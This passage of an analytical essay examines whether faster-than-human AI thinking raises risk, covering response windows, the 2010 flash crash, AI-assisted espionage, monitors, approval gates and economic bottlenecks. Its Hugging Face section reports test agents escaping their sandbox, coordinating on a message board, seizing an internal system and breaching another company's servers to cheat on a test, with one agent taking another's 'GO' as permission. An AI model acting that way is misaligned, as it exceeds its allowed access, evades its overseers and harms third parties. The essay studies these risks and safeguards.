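| 4 | It wants something that people would try to prevent, or does not care what happens to them. | Values |
| 5 | It has a way to act on the world. | Access |
| 6 | There is enough of it to rival what people can do together. | Number of copies, and to some extent speed |
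| 7 | Its actions take effect before people can stop them. | Speed, access and the pace of physical events |
| | Therefore it gets its way against their wishes. | All of the above |

Only one premise concerns speed alone. If the system reasons well enough for extra thinking to be useful, that premise implies that it can consider far more moves than people. Speed also helps the system act before people respond, unless its plan depends on something slow, such as a six-week delivery.

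Somebody can therefore accept that AI will think 100 times faster than people and still reject the conclusion. They might expect AI systems to share human values, or expect developers to give those systems very little access. Neither expectation conflicts with what Yudkowsky or Critch say about speed. A large number of human-speed systems could also be dangerous if they had the wrong values and plenty of access.

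### The aliens again, without the extras

We can isolate the effect of speed by removing two assumptions from the alien case. The box now holds only one person, who can't make copies, and this person wants what the aliens want and doesn't object to their farms. The box is still connected to the aliens' computers, and the person does office work for the aliens. The table shows how long the person waits while the aliens go about their day.

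| What an alien does | Wait at 1x | Wait at 10x | Wait at 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a five-second sentence | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Reads a memo for two minutes | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Goes to lunch for an hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Takes two weeks' holiday | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | Nearly 4 years |

At 1x the person is a remote colleague, and the argument for danger fails. At 10x the aliens can still talk to the person, though the person in the box must find the conversation tedious. The aliens would find this colleague unusually well prepared, with a considered answer to every remark, and would mainly struggle to keep up. A manager might normally check a new employee's work once in an eight-hour day, but this person would do a day's thinking in 48 minutes.

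At 100x, the person finishes a day's work about every five minutes, and the manager can hardly read it in that time. An honest misunderstanding also does more damage. If the person misreads an instruction just before the manager goes to lunch, four days of nonstop work may go in the wrong direction, and any of it that has already taken effect may be hard to undo. A well-meaning person can still cause this problem, but has no reason to attempt a takeover.

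At 100x it is also less clear that the person will keep sharing the aliens' values. Each alien year gives the person a century to think about right and wrong, mostly alone. Human opinion on slavery, women's rights and the treatment of animals has changed a great deal over periods of that length. Even if the aliens left for only two weeks, the person would have nearly four years to think, and might hold different moral views when they returned. A language model differs from the person in the box because its weights normally stay fixed while it works, but a system that kept long-term notes or continued learning could also change a great deal between human checks.

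Suppose the person does object to the farms, but there is still only one copy. At 100x, working without rest, this one mind does as much thinking as 420 full-time employees. That is the size of a medium-sized company, and an alien civilisation presumably has many of those. The aliens as a whole still do far more thinking, though none of them can fit a century-long chain of reasoning into a year. This mind could be a very well-prepared opponent and hard to catch out. It would need the copies back, or a speed far above 100x, to become a rival civilisation.

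### Objections and replies

Several of Critch's readers objected that a ten-million-fold speedup is implausible. One added that running anything like a whole brain that fast would produce far too much heat. The usual reply is that 100x is enough. If the parts of a computer are ten million times faster than those of a brain, engineers could be 100,000 times worse than evolution at making the parts work together and still reach 100x.

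That calculation shows that the hardware allows 100x, but not that anyone will achieve it. The agents that Wang and colleagues timed didn't even reach 10x.

Whether 100x would support the same conclusions is a separate question. One defender of the argument suggested imagining a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year. Very few people would want to be on that side, even if it could make its decisions in a perfectly secure room. The example works well for two sides that are otherwise equal, but it doesn't justify the comparison with plants. To a listener running at ten million times human speed, a five-second sentence lasts 19 months, and the listener might understandably stop treating the speaker as a person. At 100x the sentence lasts eight minutes. Waiting that long for every sentence would be frustrating, but people have kept up friendships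 by post with much longer delays.

Another objection is that today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they shouldn't be imagined as aliens. One listener proposed replacing the aliens in the story with a sped-up von Neumann, in a box in a world of ordinary people. The listener thought von Neumann might disapprove of factory farming, but doubted that he, or even hundreds of copies of him, would kill everybody over it.

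Yudkowsky answered on the podcast that human text can teach a system what people are like without making the system a person. He compared it to an alien actress, who can play a human convincingly and still have her own aims. The listener was unconvinced and argued that different search methods tend to find the same best solution to the same problem. Another participant replied that these methods often stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and that their starting point affects which solution they find. Two very different minds could therefore predict human text about equally well.

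The disagreement is entirely about values, so neither side can settle it by talking about speed. It also matters less to the alien story than it first seems, because the conflict arises even though the fast mind in Yudkowsky's version is a human with an ordinary objection to cruelty. Extermination is less likely with the sped-up von Neumann, but he might still decide to close the farms without asking anyone.

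Some readers made nearly the opposite complaint, that the video encourages people to think of AI as a sped-up human mind. A real system may divide the world into different concepts, and these readers would rather introduce newcomers with examples of that. Critch replied that the speed argument needs fewer assumptions. Comparing people with gorillas or ants assumes a good deal about how an AI's mind would work, while a speed advantage seems likely across many possible futures.

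His defence is reasonable for a first conversation, but the simplification can mislead. A sped-up human would be faster at everything by the same factor, which is far from true of existing systems. The picture also brings in human feelings. Another listener wondered why a mind made of code, which won't grow old, would object to waiting for slow aliens at all. In Yudkowsky's story, the situation is urgent because the animals suffer for as long as he waits. A system with some other aim might be patient, or might hurry only because it expected somebody to switch it off.

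The most practical objection is that slow motion hides the time physical events take. Thinking 100 times faster doesn't make a parcel arrive or a person answer the phone 100 times sooner. One critic worried that the video would make people forget this, and asked for at least one concrete thing a fast system could do to people that people couldn't do themselves. A reader suggested that it could talk to thousands of people at once and give each of them its full attention. But a single system at 100x could manage only about a hundred such conversations, by switching between them. It would need copies or a much higher speed to manage thousands, and each conversation would still move at the person's pace.

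Yudkowsky accepts that people would slow such systems down. In the Bankless *Transcript*, he says that his billion von Neumanns would find human hands "glacially slow" and so would want fast, reliable infrastructure of their own. They would still have to start building it at the pace of the people and machines already there. Even in the video adaptation of his story, humanity has to wait three alien days at the end for something physical to be made. At the story's speed, that is about 25 million years, 25 times as long as all the earlier work.

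## How a speed advantage changes the risk

A fast system can get ahead of the people in charge of it simply by finishing something harmful before they respond. Speed gives it longer to think before each move, lets it make several moves before anyone answers, and leaves people less calendar time to notice and correct a mistake.

Chess shows how different these effects are. A player with ten hours on the clock against an opponent's one can think more carefully, but the two still take turns, and a weak player with plenty of time often loses to a strong one with little. Even a beginner would win if allowed to make ten moves in a row, because no defence holds against that. Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. If a coach may take back a blunder only within the player's next five moves, and the player starts moving ten times as fast, the coach has a tenth as long to spot it.

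Extra time to think is mainly dangerous in a system with bad aims, which can use it to prepare a better plan or a more convincing excuse. A system with good aims would use the time to check its work. Acting repeatedly before anyone can respond matters most when there is an opponent, such as a rival firm or a supervisor the system is trying to evade, but it also multiplies innocent errors. A program that wrongly deletes one customer record a second will have deleted 600 in ten minutes. Having less time for correction is a problem whatever the system's aims, as it was with the aliens' well-meaning office worker.

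### The response window

The amount of thinking a system can do before people stop it is its speed multiple times the time they take to respond:

*T* = *s* × (*n* + *d* + *e*)

where *s* is the speed multiple, *n* the time people need to notice that something is wrong, *d* the time they need to decide what to do and *e* the time they need to do it.

| Time until people stop the system | Thinking at 1x | Thinking at 10x | Thinking at 100x |
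|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, with staff on duty | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | Nearly 17 hours |
| 1 hour, with someone on call | 1 hour | 10 hours | More than 4 days |
| 60 hours, over an unattended weekend | 2.5 days | 25 days | 250 days |

The weekend runs from eight on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning. Days in the table are 24 hours long, so 250 days is 6,000 hours of thinking, or about three years of office work. To limit a 100x system to the ten minutes of thinking that a human-speed system would get, people would have to notice, decide and act within six seconds.

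Adding copies also increases the total amount of thinking, but it doesn't lengthen any one chain of reasoning. In ten minutes, 700 copies running at human pace do about 117 hours of thinking, seven times as much as a single copy at 100x.

Like the earlier figures for subjective time, these are upper limits. The harm a system can do in the window depends on what it can reach and how quickly its actions take effect. Machines have most clearly outpaced people in financial markets and computer networks, because programs there can act without waiting for anything physical.

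### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, on the day. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and share trading.

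In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) stressed that the flash crash of May 2010 had no single culprit. Traders were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track an index of large US companies and were together worth more than $4 billion. Within minutes the disruption had spread to other markets.

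According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program sent orders equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would offer 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would offer 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared.

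This program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute, and a person could have kept that pace by entering one order a minute. But a person would probably have looked at the price and stopped. The other programs in the market were much faster. They reacted to each sale within a fraction of a second, which gave people very little time to step in.

People also had trouble seeing what was happening. For more than five minutes starting at 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive (2010). A program that acts once every millisecond can act 20,000 times in 20 seconds. Working out the causes took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

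Both speed and weak supervision did harm here. The firm had let a large sale run without a price limit, which could have caused trouble in a slower market too, but somebody might then have telephoned the firm before the price had gone far. The programs could do this harm without bad aims or any understanding of what they were doing.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, 2013) studied market data recorded to the millisecond and found many extreme price movements that lasted less than a second. They argue that markets behave differently at this timescale because people can't intervene during an event. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to judge whether a price makes sense.

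Neil Johnson, the physicist who led the study, attributes these events to crowding as well as speed. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, he says that many algorithms start doing the same thing and form a crowd that attacks one part of the market. A single fast program among slower and more varied ones might have little effect. The events also end as quickly as they begin, so most of them probably hurt only those who were trading at that moment.

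### The espionage campaign of 2025

Computer intruders, unlike the programs in finance, usually face someone trying to keep them out. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on organisations. The campaign had about 30 targets, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry about a later case. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions at each target.

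Anthropic also reported that at its busiest the operation sent several requests a second. That rate covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how much faster than a person any one agent worked. The clearest advantage was in labour, because a small group of people could pursue 30 targets without hiring 30 teams. The bad aims also came from the people, and a slower Claude would have served the same aims with more copies or more time.

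In the later Mexican case, one operator used two AI systems against nine government targets over about seven weeks. According to the wiki entry, an operation of this size would previously have taken a team. Seven weeks is also long compared with the response window, so defenders who were looking for an intruder could have caught one working at human pace or at ten times human pace.

### The attack on Hugging Face

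In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

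| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to one of the tests and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents again reach the internet and start a new message board |
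| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Less than 13 hours after those commands, agents have high-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

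The agents obtained passwords, keys, some internal data and four private code repositories. The only customer data they reached were five datasets with solutions to security tests, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets.

The agents did not set out to damage anything. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, in an account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disagree slightly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They think the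 agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway, so the fault was more than an innocent mistake. But it was also far from a plan to harm people. Some of their tasks may have had no solution, and the agents kept trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

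The longer OpenAI let the agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. A faster system would have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner and would have had more time left to act on it.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some looked for weak points while others shared findings or assigned work, and together they achieved things that none had managed alone. Most attempts failed, but the few that succeeded were enough. Hundreds of agents could test different possibilities at once, so the work divided well, as did the financial analysis that Kim and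 colleagues gave to teams of agents.

Evidence of very fast agents is harder to find. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A practised person can type a command every 11 seconds, although not for 24 hours without a break. Divided among 700 agents, that day's total is only 11 actions each. The real pace must have been higher, because these records leave out the agents' reasoning and messages, and Hugging Face may not have recovered everything. Even so, the figures are compatible with agents that individually worked no faster than people.

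Time still mattered a good deal to Hugging Face, because 11 July was a Saturday. If everything had happened ten times more slowly, the agents would have needed 130 hours instead of 13 to get as far, which would have taken them to about the end of the following working week. Staff would have been back at work on Monday, and they did detect the real intrusion early that week. Fewer agents working at the same speed might also have taken that long.

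Slower agents would have made less difference for OpenAI. The break-in came two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after OpenAI's own team first saw agents breaking the rules. That was probably enough time to stop the agents if someone had decided to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

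OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product, and it had improved its monitoring tools during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. But if the claim is even roughly right, people working at ordinary speed could have ended the episode. The agents had enough time because supervision was weak, and they were able to use that time because there were so many of them.

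### Faster defenders and monitors

AI can speed up defence as well as attack. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorted through security alerts, then used AI agents to analyse the attack records. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. At one minute per recorded action, a person would have needed more than seven working weeks to read through them all.

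Hugging Face first tried commercial models for that analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. The analysis also came after the intrusion, so it helped with the repairs but couldn't shorten the attack.

A fast monitor shortens only the part of the response that it performs. Suppose it detects a problem in five seconds and then alerts a person. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they use the whole half hour, a 10x system gets another five hours of thinking and a 100x system gets 50 hours. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown with no person involved, which could cut the whole response to seconds, even on a weekend.

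The monitor then has to be reliable, because nobody checks its decision first. Suppose it had read the 70,000 messages from July and wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand. It would have raised up to 70 false alarms in five days, and if each triggered an automatic shutdown, each would have interrupted legitimate work. Staff would have spent up to 35 hours investigating them, at half an hour each. The people in charge would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and it would then miss more real problems.

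Missed warnings matter less when a system makes many noisy attempts. A monitor that recognises only one suspicious action in a hundred still has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of a hundred such actions, if its misses are independent of each other. The Hugging Face agents gave defenders thousands of chances to catch them, but a single fast system that spent the weekend thinking and acted once would give only one. The misses may also not be independent, because if the monitor is a similar model to the one it watches, both may make the same misjudgement every time. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of their own reading to AI, and they describe their assistants as "often-unreliable AI agents".

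### Approval before action

People could instead make a system wait for permission before doing anything hard to undo. In the chess example, this restores turn-taking, so the fast player can still think longer but can't make ten moves in a row. The person who gives permission also decides how long to spend on the decision.

The cost is easy to work out. If a system does *w* hours of work, measured at human pace, between one approval and the next, and each approval takes *a* hours, its overall speed is

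*w* / (*w*/*s* + *a*)

times human pace. With approvals that take five minutes, the result depends mostly on how often they come.

| Work between approvals | Overall speed of a 10x system | Overall speed of a 100x system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7x | 2x |
| 1 hour | 5.5x | 11x |
| 8 hours | 9.1x | 49x |
| 40 hours | 9.8x | 83x |

Nobody can properly review a week's work in five minutes. In GDPval, experts spent 109 minutes reviewing work that took a person 404 minutes to do. With reviews that thorough, a 10x system would work at 2.7 times human speed, including review time, and a 100x system at 3.6 times. If people had to carefully approve everything, that would remove most of the difference between the two systems and most of the reason to buy the faster one.

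A company with competitors will find that hard to accept. If it checks its 100x system after every hour's worth of work and a rival checks only after every eight hours' worth, the rival gets more than four times as much done. Each company therefore has a reason to check less often than it would like. By its own account, OpenAI faced significant expense and delays to its research when it waited after the July attack, pausing part of its training and holding back its largest planned training run.

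Approving only the risky actions would take much less of people's time than approving every action. A system could read and write drafts freely, for example, but need permission to send money or change someone else's computer. It is hard to list the risky actions in advance and to make sure the system can't take them without permission. OpenAI had meant its agents to have no open route to the internet, so nobody was waiting to approve what they did there.

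The permission also has to come from the right person. OpenAI describes an exchange in which an agent recognised that it shouldn't run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. A supervisor would have had six minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and object.

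### Trading halts

Stock markets have had some success with slowing machines down. During the flash crash, at 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard stopped trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds. The pause was too short for people to meet and discuss what to do, but it gave more buyers time to appear. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more "deep breath mechanisms" of this sort. From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 percent within five minutes. A program applied this rule, so nobody had to notice the price move for trading to stop, and people had time to think once it had.

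Halting trading is easier than halting AI systems for several reasons. A market safeguard only has to track a number, whereas a monitor of AI agents has to judge whether an action is allowed. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, so nobody loses ground to a rival who keeps trading, but AI companies have no equivalent institution that could stop them all. Closing a market for five minutes also does little harm, but if an AI system is running a power grid or defending a network against an attack, switching it off for that long may be more dangerous than letting it continue.

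## What a fast mind still has to wait for

People can slow a machine down on purpose by requiring approvals or halting trading, but most work also contains delays that nobody chose. Cells take days to grow in a dish, a supplier takes six weeks to deliver a part, and a committee meets once a month. A fast system has to wait for these just as a person does. Sceptics of the speed argument conclude that a 100x system would finish most jobs only a little sooner than a 10x one, because thinking is only part of the work.

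### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl provided the standard way to work this out in the 1960s, when he asked how much a computer gains if only part of a program can run faster. If a share *p* of a task is thinking, measured by the time a person would spend on it, and the thinking runs *N* times faster, the whole task runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting for deliveries. A 10x system does the thinking in 9 days and still waits 10, so it finishes in 19 days. A 100x system does the thinking in less than a day and finishes in about 11. Even an infinitely fast system would need 10.

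| Share of the task that is thinking | Overall speed at 10x | Overall speed at 100x | Overall speed with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

A 100x system is much faster than a 10x system only on tasks that are almost all thinking. If thinking is half of a task, the 100x system finishes it only 9 percent faster. Thinking has to make up about 93 percent of the task for the 100x system to be twice as fast overall, and nearly 99 percent for it to be five times as fast.

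A fast system can work on something else while it waits, which gets more projects done but doesn't finish any one of them sooner.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". He criticised it in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. What Is Future (2013) dates the post to late 2008. He was answering a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI learns to design proteins within hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it has the parts for a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

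Kelly imagines that such an AI appears on 12 February 2045, and expects that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

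His argument works well against the two-day scenario. But he also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That goes too far, because people sometimes learn new things from old data. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades of slow experiments. It then predicted many shapes that nobody had measured, which replaced some of those experiments with computing.

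Kelly ends by telling readers they can relax. This doesn't follow, because his examples are mostly benefits, such as curing cancer or extending life, and a system can do harm by breaking into a server without knowing how cells age.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and the two-day scenario in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what AI could achieve if things go well. The powerful AI he describes can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". He based the figure on the AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. These are rates of reading and writing, like tokens per second, so they don't give a speed multiple. He repeated the definition in his January 2026 essay.

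He expects five things to limit what such a system can do. The last column of the table applies his list to speed.

| Limit | One of Amodei's examples | What faster thinking would change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals | Only the time between experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physics, which has too few collider results | Little, until somebody builds a bigger collider |
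| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies that attract one another | Predictions would reach slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Little, if the system obeys the law |
| Physical laws | The number of transistors that fit on a chip | Nothing |

In a complex system, small errors can grow so quickly that extra effort improves a forecast very little. If errors double every day, starting with measurements 100 times more accurate extends the useful forecast by less than a week.

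Unlike the other constraints, the human ones depend on the system's aims. Amodei writes that an AI with good aims wouldn't break laws or harm people to save time. One with bad aims might skip a five-year clinical trial, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Dario Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few researchers often make such discoveries. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If they were mainly missing the idea, better or faster thinkers could have had it much sooner. The example is weak evidence, because such ideas look more obvious in hindsight,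 and biologists spent some of those years on experiments that showed what CRISPR does.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one. Both would require a speedup of at least 100. He treats them differently because some delays are fixed. If building new instruments and running the first animal studies took two years, nothing that depended on them could happen within one year, but a ten-year programme would still have eight years left.

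In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei assumes AIs only a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster. The commenter expects AIs to become radically smarter, faster and more numerous within the forecast's 5 to 10 years. That may be a good criticism of the forecast, but even Amodei assumes millions of copies smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and he still expects biology to speed up only about tenfold. By his reasoning, a system with only speed would presumably achieve less.

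### The economics of weak links

Economists have turned the same idea into a model of the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, where plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Their simplest example is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

where *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task.

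With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If both tasks have an output of 1, the total is 0.5. Raising the first task's output to 10 brings the total to 0.91, and raising it to 100 brings it to 0.99. These totals are 1.8 and 2.0 times the original, the same speedups Amdahl's law gives for a task that is half thinking.

Jones and Tonetti simulated future growth with a fuller model. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, compared with about 2 percent over the past 150 years. If AI makes the entire economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the date shows that even the extreme case takes decades. The results are preliminary, and they depend on using ChatGPT to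 identify which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement the two economists themselves call "heroic".

Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. This outcome seems obvious now, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by today.

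But a human-level AI could also decide what to calculate, which would remove one of the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to their views on bottlenecks, so the two groups could agree on how fast AI thinks and still disagree about growth.

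Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much a research laboratory with a fixed budget would gain. In his main example, a third of the budget goes on tasks that machines already do. If those machines become λ times more productive, the laboratory's rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − (1 − 1/√λ)/3)²

With infinitely productive machines, this comes to 2.25. Amdahl's law would give 1.5, because a third of the work disappears. But the laboratory also saves a third of its budget, which it can spend on the remaining work to gain another factor of 1.5.

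The table compares this with a case in which AI also takes over 90 percent of the tasks that human researchers do now. It assumes that machines currently do half of all research tasks. The figures for 10 and 100 times follow from his formulas.

| Increase in machine productivity | Machines keep their present tasks | AI also takes over 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7x | 14x |
| 100 times | 2.0x | 59x |
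| Infinite | 2.25x | 225x |

The increase in productivity could come from faster thinking at the same running cost, or from better work. Either way, raising productivity from 10 to 100 times achieves little until AI can do most of the research. The figure for the bottleneck's strength in this example comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people, so the figure may not hold for AI.

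### Slow adoption

New technology also has to wait for people to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change.

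Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the problems this causes are now clear. A faster AI might design a replacement in a week, but governments would still have to agree to buy it, and controllers would have to learn to use it.

Adoption can also speed up suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after they came out. Then OpenAI added a feature that chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Having to choose a model had held users back, and the feature removed that step without requiring them to learn anything.

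Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's benefits and risks both arrive when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. This is truer of the benefits than of the risks, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for hospitals or governments to change how they work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before OpenAI had offered them to customers. One could count giving agents a route to the internet as deployment, but deployment in that sense can happen by accident in an afternoon.

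### Ways around the slow steps

A good planner can often shrink the slow part of a task, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds, one of which works, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take nearly ten years on average. If the chemist can mix compounds and test them in batches, each test can rule out half of those that remain, so ten weeks are enough. With a thousand test tubes and enough assistants, the chemist could test every compound separately in one week.

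A slow thinker could also come up with the batch method, and the thousand test tubes require money rather than speed. Speed helps when a slow thinker wouldn't have time to look for a better method. In less than four days, a 100x system could spend a subjective year planning an experiment.

Better planning can save much more time than faster thinking. If a person spends half of a task thinking and half waiting, a system that thinks 10 times as fast finishes the task 1.8 times as fast. A system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it 2.0 times as fast. If the 10x system also plans the work so that the waiting falls to a fifth, it finishes 6.7 times as fast.

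Amodei expects AI to make this kind of saving in biology. It could learn more from a first round of experiments, focus the second on the most important questions, and run many experiments at once. It might also develop cell tests or simulations that better predict what a drug will do in people. He thinks the slow steps will hold AI back at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them. Simulation works best where people already know the rules, as in much of engineering. For a poorly understood cell, Kelly's objection still applies, because only experiments on real cells can show whether the simulation is right.

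A system with a broad goal can also choose work that involves little waiting. To make money, for example, it can write software or trade shares instead of building a factory. Its speed across all the tasks in the economy may then matter less than its speed at the few it picks.

Charles Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. A new medicine has to pass every stage from the laboratory to the patient, while an intruder may need only one flaw in a bank's software. The intruder can find the flaw, exploit it and copy data entirely on computers. Some useful work is also entirely digital, including finding and repairing the same flaws.

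### Software, persuasion, biology and factories

The table applies the arithmetic to one example of each kind of work. The human times are rough guesses, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

| Work | At human speed | At 10x | At 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 8 hours of programming, then 10 minutes of automatic tests | 8 hours 10 minutes | 58 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Persuasion: one message and the reply | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
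| Laboratory biology: 2 weeks of planning and analysis, 2 weeks of growing cells | 28 days | 15.4 days | 14.1 days |
| Factory: 6 months of design, 30 months of construction | 36 months | 30.6 months | 30.1 months |

Software gains the most from faster thinking. Benjamin Jones groups software design with pure mathematics, as a field where thinking may be nearly all of the work. But once code can be written quickly, waiting matters more. In the Bun port, the copies of Claude wrote so few tokens a second that writing may have taken less than a tenth of their time. A faster system would also have shortened the reading, but compilers, tests and slow disks would not have run any faster. Programs that need long computing runs to test, as in AI research, involve even more waiting.

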